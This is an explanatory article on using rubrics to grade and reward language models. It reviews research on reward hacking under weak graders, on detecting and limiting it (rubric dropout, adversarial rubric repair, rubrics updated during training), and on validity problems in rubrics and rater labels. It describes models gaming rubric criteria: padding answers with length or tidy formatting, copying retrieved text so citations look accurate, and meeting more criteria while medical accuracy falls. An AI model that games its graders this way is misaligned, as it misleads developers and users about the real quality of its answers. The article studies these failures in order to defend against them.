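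Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for hacking without being told which feature was planted. It compares answers from early and late in training, suggests a possible shortcut, and estimates when the shortcut became common. Across the six runs, the best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A developer can make the same comparison by hand, reading high-scoring answers from early and late in training side by side.

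### Stronger graders

A stronger grader gives the model fewer undeserved credits to learn from. On the original model's answers to science prompts, 19.8% of GPT-4o-mini's labels credited a criterion that the panel rejected, compared with 5.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's. On medical prompts, the figures were 10.3% and 4.8%.

Stronger grading also reduced the harm to overall quality but didn't prevent it. When models judged the answers without the rubrics, the medical model's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. The science model's rating fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

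Using a stronger model as the training grader is expensive, since the grader has to read every answer the model writes during training. *Rubric Dropout* used the stronger model only for a test every 20 steps, because it cost 20 times as much as the training grader. Tests at that interval are frequent enough to show when scores from the training grader are still rising but scores from the stronger model have started to fall.

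### A signal for stopping

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without paying for a stronger grader. They call their measure the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

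A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative because the model wrote the answers when given the rubric and assigns them a lower probability without it. If the gap moves towards zero, the model's ordinary answers are becoming more like the ones it writes when given the rubric.

Those answers are hard to match. According to the panel, the original medical model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak grader never raised its score without the rubric above 0.38.

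In each of the four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing partway through training, roughly when the panel's score peaked. The weak grader's own score was highest at or near the end of training, so it did not show this change.

But stopping at the right time helped only a little. In the medical runs with the weak grader, checkpoints chosen by the gap had panel scores at most 0.13 percentage points below the best, while those chosen by the weak grader's score were between 0.45 and 1.81 points below it.

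The gap also can't show what the rubric omits, because it measures how close the model is to answers written for that rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet the panel preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's when it judged without the rubrics.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* changes the reward instead of the grader. At each training step, the method randomly ignores some of the criteria for each prompt but keeps at least three. It scores all the answers to a prompt in that step on the same criteria, so the algorithm can still compare them fairly. Tests use the full rubric.

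Dropping some criteria at random during training is meant to make shortcuts less reliable. Suppose a model learns to open every answer with a tidy list, which always satisfies the criterion "well organised". With a fixed rubric, that habit earns points at every step. If the software drops half the criteria each time, the habit earns points only about half the time, while an answer that is better in many ways still tends to do well. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

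GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen3 models of three sizes during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, scored them on separate benchmarks. The table shows the average score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave between steps 400 and 600, as a percentage.

| Model size | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
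| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline late in training and did little to raise the best score. The largest medical model peaked at 31.2 with the full rubric and 31.5 with dropout. A developer who tested regularly with a stronger judge and kept the best version would have gained almost nothing from dropout on medical prompts and about two points on science. The largest science model still lost 16.4 points after its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

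The medical gains may not be real, because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, whose second dropout run scored 23.1, slightly below the 23.2 for the full rubric. The science gains for the largest model are more convincing, because dropping 30% of the criteria also raised its score, by 6.4 points.

On medical prompts, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria gave higher scores than the full rubric, but dropping 60% gave a lower score, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse than the unchanged rubric, with a score of 27.0. The extra weight may have increased the pressure on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

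Many rubrics state the same requirement more than once, which weakens dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and the software drops each one 50% of the time, independently of the others, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. This raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the medical setting with repeated runs, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to just under 1 point.

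Dropout can't add a missing criterion. If none of the fall criteria penalises invented tests, scoring answers on half of those criteria won't penalise invented tests either.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically searches for bad answers that would still get full marks. One model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. A grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer much worse. A third model then rewrites the rubric. The system keeps the new version only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

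In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for the capital of France. The original rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

The researchers tested the repaired rubrics by using them to predict which of two answers was better in nine sets of existing comparisons. The average accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%, and some repairs may have penalised good answers. On one group of comparisons, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional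 ones.

The researchers then trained three small models with rubrics for 2,000 prompts. Their rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though some of the margins were small. Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, for example, was 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the next best method.

Yang and colleagues infer that the method reduces reward hacking from win rates adjusted for length and formatting, two common ways of raising a score without improving an answer. This evidence is indirect because, unlike Mahmoud's team, they did not track undeserved credits during training. The method also relies on models to recognise defects, so the rubric won't cover a factual error that the judging model fails to detect.

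### Updating the rubric during training

A model may find shortcuts during training that nobody foresaw. Rezaei and colleagues address this in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* by adding criteria as the model changes. For each prompt, they pair eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. After removing duplicates, the researchers add about eight criteria to the human-written rubric and use the combined rubric to calculate the reward.

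In one example, a rubric for a question on how to test for carbon dioxide gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. The original rubric gives both full marks, so training on its scores doesn't reward the model for the useful addition over the irrelevant one. Comparing the two answers can reveal the difference.

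The researchers also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. The error in each training update is then at most a constant multiplied by the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding missing criteria lowers this limit, but the result doesn't show that o3-mini will find them.

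They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of rubric and tested it on AlpacaEval. The second column adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics only | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Plus new criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
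| Plus new criteria from comparisons with the model's previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The human-written rubrics raised the plain win rate by more than 16 points, but the gain disappears after the adjustment. The model apparently won more often because its answers were longer, which fits what Mahmoud and colleagues found. The new criteria produced a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the first column suggests. After the adjustment, a fixed list of general requirements did nearly as well as one of the two versions with new criteria, and it is much cheaper to use.

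Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, update rubrics while training an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. They start with criteria based on search results for each question and keep these throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the model's reports and proposes two kinds of new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful information that the model has found but the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative criteria penalise unwanted behaviour, including reward hacking. For example, a negative criterion can discourage the model from copying retrieved text word for word, which could make its citations look more accurate.

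To keep the rubric short, the software removes any new criterion on which all the reports get the same score. Of the rest, it keeps those on which the scores vary most.

Without the new criteria, the trained model's average benchmark score was up to 2 points lower than with them, and the gap grew as training went on. That is a small part of the total improvement, since reinforcement learning raised the model's score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. These benchmarks also use rubrics, so a model that learned to include more of what rubrics usually reward could score higher without being more useful to readers.

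The method didn't depend on a strong grader. In the original setup, GPT-4.1 wrote the new criteria and a smaller GPT model graded the reports. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from, for both tasks, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. This is encouraging for developers who can't afford a strong grader, although problems with a weak one might appear only later in training.

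Keeping the criteria on which scores vary most seems to conflict with *Rubric Dropout*, which found that giving such criteria more weight made results worse. The results may differ because Shao's team kept adding new criteria, while the reweighted rubric was a fixed list that the model could gradually learn to exploit. Removing criteria that no longer separate the reports is also risky. Once the model stops copying text, every report gets the same score on the criterion against copying, and the software deletes it. The model could then start copying again until GPT-4.1 detected it, so a developer may want to keep penalties for known shortcuts in the rubric permanently.

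## What a rubric leaves out

A developer who notices that a rubric has no penalty for invented facts can add one. Other omissions are harder to fix because they would remain even if every criterion were sensible.

### Two threats to validity

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick, a psychologist at ETS, ties validity to the conclusions people draw from test scores, not to the test itself. He identifies two main threats to those conclusions. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test covers too little of the quality people want to measure. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to that quality.

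The fall rubric suffers from both if its total is supposed to show how "appropriately cautious" an answer is.

| Feature of an answer | Part of appropriate caution? | Changes the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent assessment | yes | yes |
| Admits what a text message can't reveal | yes | no |
| Tells the user when to call an ambulance | yes | no |
| Buries a question about blood thinners among 40 others | hardly | yes |
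| Uses phrasing that only a lenient grader would accept | no | yes |

Adding a criterion to cover something a rubric leaves out can also make the score reflect something irrelevant. Suppose the developer adds 2 points for "Admits what it cannot know from a message". The rubric now covers more of what caution means, but a model can earn the points with a stock disclaimer, so the total partly measures style. R Computing Lab's *Unified validity and threats*, a textbook chapter, treats validity as a matter of degree, so the developer can ask whether the new criterion improves the rubric overall.

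### Judging an answer as a whole

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, the Australian education researcher Sadler (2009) argues that experts see things in a complex piece of work that no list written in advance can capture. He was writing about university assignments such as essays and designs. He thinks that even markers who never made mistakes would give many assignments different grades depending on whether they scored separate criteria or judged the whole.

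Many academics recognised the problem when Sadler discussed it with them. A marker may find an essay brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. Many markers trust their overall judgment more than the separate scores, and quietly adjust the scores until the total matches that judgment. Sometimes they know exactly what the criteria leave out, but they can't openly give credit for it because they have promised students to grade only by the published criteria.

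The same thing could happen with the father's fall. A model might answer, "Call an ambulance now and stay with him. Have his medicines ready to show the crew." A doctor might think this the best reply to a frightened relative. It would earn 5 out of 10 because it doesn't name confusion as a warning sign or ask about blood thinners, even though the crew would learn about those from the medicines.

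Sadler gives several reasons for such mismatches. Any list of criteria leaves some out. He collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, while a typical rubric has 6 to 12. Some qualities may also be impossible to put into words, and people learn to recognise them only through experience. Adding up points also ignores how criteria affect each other. For example, Answer C's warning about confusion would be worth more if the answer also told the user what to do.

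The developer can repair part of the last problem. If y₁ stands for urgent advice, y₂ for the warning, y₃ for the question about blood thinners and y₄ for saying that waiting is safe, the original total is

5y₁ + 3y₂ + 2y₃ − 4y₄

The developer could instead count the warning and the question only when the answer also gives urgent advice:

5y₁ + 3y₁y₂ + 2y₁y₃ − 4y₄

Answer B keeps its 5 points and answer C falls to zero, which breaks their tie. But this approach soon becomes unmanageable as criteria are added. Four criteria form 6 pairs, while the 20 to 43 criteria that Sharma and colleagues' experts wrote for each research request would form 190 to 903. For this reason, Sadler doubts that more elaborate formulas would be practical.

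Unlike his markers, developers also haven't promised to keep the criteria the same, so they can add one when an unexpectedly good answer reveals a gap, provided they relabel the earlier answers. Adding criteria doesn't help, though, with qualities nobody can describe.

Sadler concludes that judging the whole can give a truer grade because it can take more into account, but this is the weakest step in his argument. A marker who is free to notice anything can also be swayed by neat presentation, tiredness or the quality of the previous essay. In Messick's terms, a list risks covering too little, while an overall judgment lets in more that is irrelevant. Sadler himself describes these failings of traditional holistic grading and says the faults of preset criteria don't establish a case for holistic grading. He also excludes from his objection work whose quality consists entirely of things an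 assessor can check, such as whether a program is correct, efficient and robust. The objection therefore matters more for judging advice to a worried relative than for checking a value in a patient's records.

*The reply from research on rubrics.* Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 93 excerpts from 27 publications and compared the criticisms with the evidence. With a few exceptions, they found that the evidence was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and some assumed that teachers use rubrics only for final grades. Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* summarises the review's findings on five main criticisms:

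| Criticism of rubrics | Evidence the review found |
|---|---|
| They standardise work and narrow the curriculum | little |
| Students merely comply with the criteria | little |
| Introducing a rubric doesn't work by itself | little |
| Separate criteria have inherent limits | little |
| The meaning of criteria depends on context | little |

According to the summary, the remaining objections largely disappear when teachers use rubrics to give feedback instead of grades.

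This reply is fair to Sadler's evidence, since conversations with academics can't show how often a rubric gives the wrong grade. But it doesn't refute his logical point that a simple sum can't represent criteria that depend on each other. It is also less reassuring for AI developers than for teachers. Benchmarks and rewards work much more like final grades than feedback, because the total decides the outcome. There is also much stronger evidence of models complying with criteria than Panadero and Jonsson found for students. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model learned to satisfy more criteria while its answers became less accurate.

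### Losing the range of opinion

A rubric that perfectly captured one expert's judgment would still leave out the views of people who disagreed with that expert. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) says that a developer should choose between two aims before collecting labels. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own opinions, as they would in a survey, while under prescriptive guidelines they apply one view, whether or not they share it.

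The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines changes the meaning of disagreement between raters. With prescriptive guidelines, disagreement indicates that raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the developer should fix whichever it is. With descriptive guidelines, disagreement may be what the developer wanted to record. In that case, low kappa doesn't indicate bad data, and reducing the labels to a majority vote discards the minority's opinion.

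To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

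Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. Detailed guidelines raised it greatly, but the short definition did not. People given the short definition disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their own opinions, so they seem to have used their personal views even though the instructions asked them to apply criteria.

When a rubric uses a phrase such as "appropriately warm", raters may report their own tastes, while the developer takes their labels to show whether replies meet a standard. The labels are also a poor survey of those tastes. If 70% of raters mark a reply "met", nobody can tell whether the others disliked it, misread the instructions or guessed what the developer wanted.

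A proper survey is expensive. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that collected opinions on toxicity from 641 people, but on only 15 examples. They also cite research in eight countries, where people differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language was but agreed that support for mass murder was very harmful. A developer could therefore run a small pilot to find the questions people disagree on, and spend most of the survey budget on those.

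Choosing one view is often justified. A hospital that deploys a chatbot needs it to follow one policy on head injuries, whatever individual doctors prefer. The experiment shows that detailed guidelines can get people to apply such a policy consistently, but it could not show that the policy was right. To define "appropriately cautious", the developer might first survey patients, carers and clinicians, then write a prescriptive rubric and keep the survey results so that others can see whose preferences the developer set aside.

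### More than one reasonable label

A single rater can also find two labels reasonable for the same output. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two causes. The text may be ambiguous because the reader lacks context, or the concept may be vague because nobody has defined it well.

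A rubric may ask whether the answer "Get him seen tonight if you can; otherwise keep an eye on him" implies that waiting is safe. A rater may think that "yes" and "no" are both reasonable. On the usual form, the rater must choose one, which is called forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues would let the rater tick both, and they call the ticked labels a response set.

Suppose 20% of raters accept only "yes", 40% accept only "no" and 40% accept both. If everyone in the last group picks "no" when they have to choose, then

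forced "yes" labels = 20% + (0 × 40%) = 20%

raters who find "yes" reasonable = 20% + 40% = 60%

The developer sees only the 20%, and would see the same figure if the other 80% had all thought "no" was the only reasonable label. Adding raters won't reveal the difference, because the form has no place to record whether a rater thought another label was also reasonable.

The missing information can lead a developer to pick the wrong model grader. For example, a developer might have 100 answers, of which 40 plainly don't imply that waiting is safe, 30 plainly do, and 30 are like the "if you can" answer. If the developer wants to block any answer that at least half of people could reasonably read as saying that waiting is safe, the grader should block the last two groups, or 60 answers. The table compares two invented graders.

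| | Grader P | Grader Q |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly safe answers | all correct | all correct |
| Plainly unsafe answers | misses 5 of 30 | all correct |
| The 30 borderline answers | says "no" to all | says "yes" to all |
| Matches the majority of forced labels | 95% | 70% |
| Makes the decision the developer wants | 65% | 100% |

A developer who used forced labels to compare the graders would confidently choose P, although it is worse even on the plain cases. P looks good because it decides doubtful cases the same way the raters do, but the developer's policy requires the opposite decision.

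Guerdan and colleagues ran experiments with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models, and found that graders chosen with the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

In one case study, an earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* compared five graders on comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. The results call for some caution because the existing labels were forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often two of the graders then made the same decision as people about whether to allow a comment.

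| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The grader that agreed most with the majority label was always Claude Sonnet 3.5. It was the best of the five graders if the assumed share was 20% or less, but not if the share was 30% or more. Which grader was best therefore depended on a share that nobody had measured. Mistral Small's rise from 6% to 100% suggests that the last assumption made nearly every comment count as toxic, and that Mistral Small labelled nearly everything toxic, which would make it useless in practice however well it scored.

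The finding that forced choices hide information is better supported than any particular ranking of graders. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, the developer can recover the response sets from forced labels only if the form has an option for every combination of labels that a rater might consider reasonable. For a yes/no criterion, adding "maybe" is enough if the instructions reserve it for cases where both labels are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item on a form with "maybe" was as useful for choosing a grader as three ratings per item on a form without it.

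A "maybe" label means that the criterion doesn't settle the case. It differs from "partially satisfied", which describes how far an answer meets a criterion and which worked badly in Sharma and colleagues' tests. The developer still has to decide what to do with answers labelled "maybe". Blocking anything that half of people could read as dangerous is a policy choice, and a different threshold might suit a chatbot that gives cooking advice.

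Forced choice does less damage when people and graders tend to favour the same label in doubtful cases. It can also be adequate when the criterion is as plain as "Asks about blood thinners". A developer could test whether it is adequate by collecting response sets from raters on a small sample and checking how often they tick more than one label.

### Facts and verdicts

Rubrics often replace one difficult question with several easier ones. For example, a developer asks whether an answer has certain features, then uses the replies to decide whether it breaks a safety policy. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this can produce a different verdict from the one people give when asked directly.

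The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, rules about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 pictures or comments and had 20 people from each of two groups label every item.

People in the factual group only said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. The other group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their verdict. If a rule is just a list of features, the two methods should give the same result.

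The share of people whose labels amounted to a violation differed between the two groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 20 points for meals and dogs. The factual group's labels usually produced more violations. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals. It was significant for 63% of the meals on which members of the factual group substantially disagreed with each other.

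The researchers told another group the purpose of the labels, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, but still asked only about features. The results still differed from direct verdicts, so not knowing the purpose didn't explain the gap.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation, because a wrong verdict could harm someone. This is plausible but untested, and the results don't obviously support it. The gap was larger for meals and dogs than for someone's clothes or words, where one might expect people to be most careful.

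Part of the gap may arise because each extra question adds another chance of error. If a person has an independent 10% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of three questions, they will give at least one wrong "yes" 27% of the time. A single question about the verdict gives them only one chance to make that mistake. Long rubrics make this worse. If an answer fails whenever a grader finds any of ten serious errors, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of faultless answers will fail.

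The difference carried over into models trained on these verdicts. When tested against direct verdicts, models trained on verdicts built from factual labels were less accurate than models trained on direct verdicts, and they found violations too often. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from making 20–40% of the training labels wrong or removing 50–95% of the training data.

A developer who wants to predict how people would enforce a rule should therefore ask people directly whether the rule has been broken. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that even Röttger's prescriptive guidelines don't do this. Labellers who follow them have clear criteria, but they judge whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech, not whether it violates a policy.

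The direct verdict isn't always better, though. With medical advice, a lenient verdict could leave a patient at home with a serious injury, so the stricter result from separate factual checks might be preferable. These checks also show which feature caused a failure. A reasonable compromise is to keep them, collect direct verdicts on a few hundred of the same answers, and adjust the scoring rule if it fails many answers that people would accept.

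### Defining the concept first

Several of these losses begin when a developer writes criteria before deciding what the value means. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies ideas about validity from the social sciences to computer systems. Wallach and colleagues extend this approach to generative AI, and want developers to define the concept they want to measure before they write criteria.

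For medical advice, the definition might be: "An answer is appropriately cautious if it recommends the urgency that a competent clinician would infer from the message, and says what further information would change that recommendation." Under this definition, a benchmark needs some patients who can safely wait. The definition also explains the question about blood thinners, and suggests that an answer should say how the reply to that question would affect the advice.

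A definition of what the rubric is meant to measure lets people dispute that definition separately from the rubric's criteria. A carer can challenge the definition because they think needless hospital visits should count for more, while a rater can challenge a criterion because they can't tell whether "keep an eye on him" counts as urgent advice. If the developer has only the rubric, both objections look like disputes about its wording.

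The developer can also test the scores against the definition. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of model graders, lists several kinds of evidence from Jacobs and Wallach's framework. The table applies four of them to the fall rubric.

| Kind of validity | What the developer would check |
|---|---|
| Content | Whether the criteria cover every part of the definition |
| Convergent | Whether totals rise and fall with doctors' own ratings of caution |
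| Predictive | Whether users who follow high-scoring advice have fewer missed injuries and needless visits |
| Hypothesis | Whether a model told to reassure users scores lower, as one would expect |

A developer can't answer any of these questions by measuring agreement between raters. The predictive test is by far the hardest, because the developer would have to find out what happened to real patients. The other tests need mostly expert time and a set of varied answers.

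One objection to defining a value first is that people often can't do so until they have seen outputs. Shankar and colleagues, for example, found that practitioners changed their criteria while grading. A developer can address this by treating the first definition as a draft and revising it openly. A more serious limitation is that a definition can reword the difficulty without resolving it. "The urgency that a competent clinician would infer" still depends on which clinicians the developer asks, as the disagreements among HealthBench's physicians suggest. Another limitation is that Wallach and colleagues' position paper supports the approach with argument rather than experiments. A useful experiment would give two teams the same value, have only one define it before writing a rubric, and compare how well their rubrics predict independent expert judgments.

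### What an unwritten standard leaves out

Judgments made without a rubric also leave things out. Diederich's readers had no criteria, and each ignored something, but nobody could know what until the researchers analysed thousands of grades. It is just as hard to see what a reward model leaves out.

An outsider can at least look for what a written rubric leaves out. An emergency nurse could read the fall rubric in a minute and ask why it doesn't mention ambulances. Röttger and colleagues count this as a major advantage of prescriptive guidelines, because they make the chosen view visible, so people can review, challenge and disagree with it.

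Sadler warns that a careful procedure creates a "veil of rigour" that makes a grade harder to question, even when the criteria are poorly chosen. A score of 0.5 looks more objective than a doctor's remark that an answer "isn't quite right", although the remark may contain more information. People also can't challenge a rubric they haven't seen. For example, most users couldn't have challenged OpenAI's instruction about warmth before it leaked.

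A developer can find out what a rubric is missing by comparing its scores with experts' overall judgments. Some experts rate a sample of answers without seeing the criteria, while other people score the same answers with the rubric. The developer then reads the answers on which the two results differ most. The rubric may be missing a criterion if an answer the experts admired scored low, or a penalty if an answer they thought dangerous scored high. The experts will sometimes be wrong, so asking them to explain their ratings afterwards helps the developer decide whether to change the rubric.
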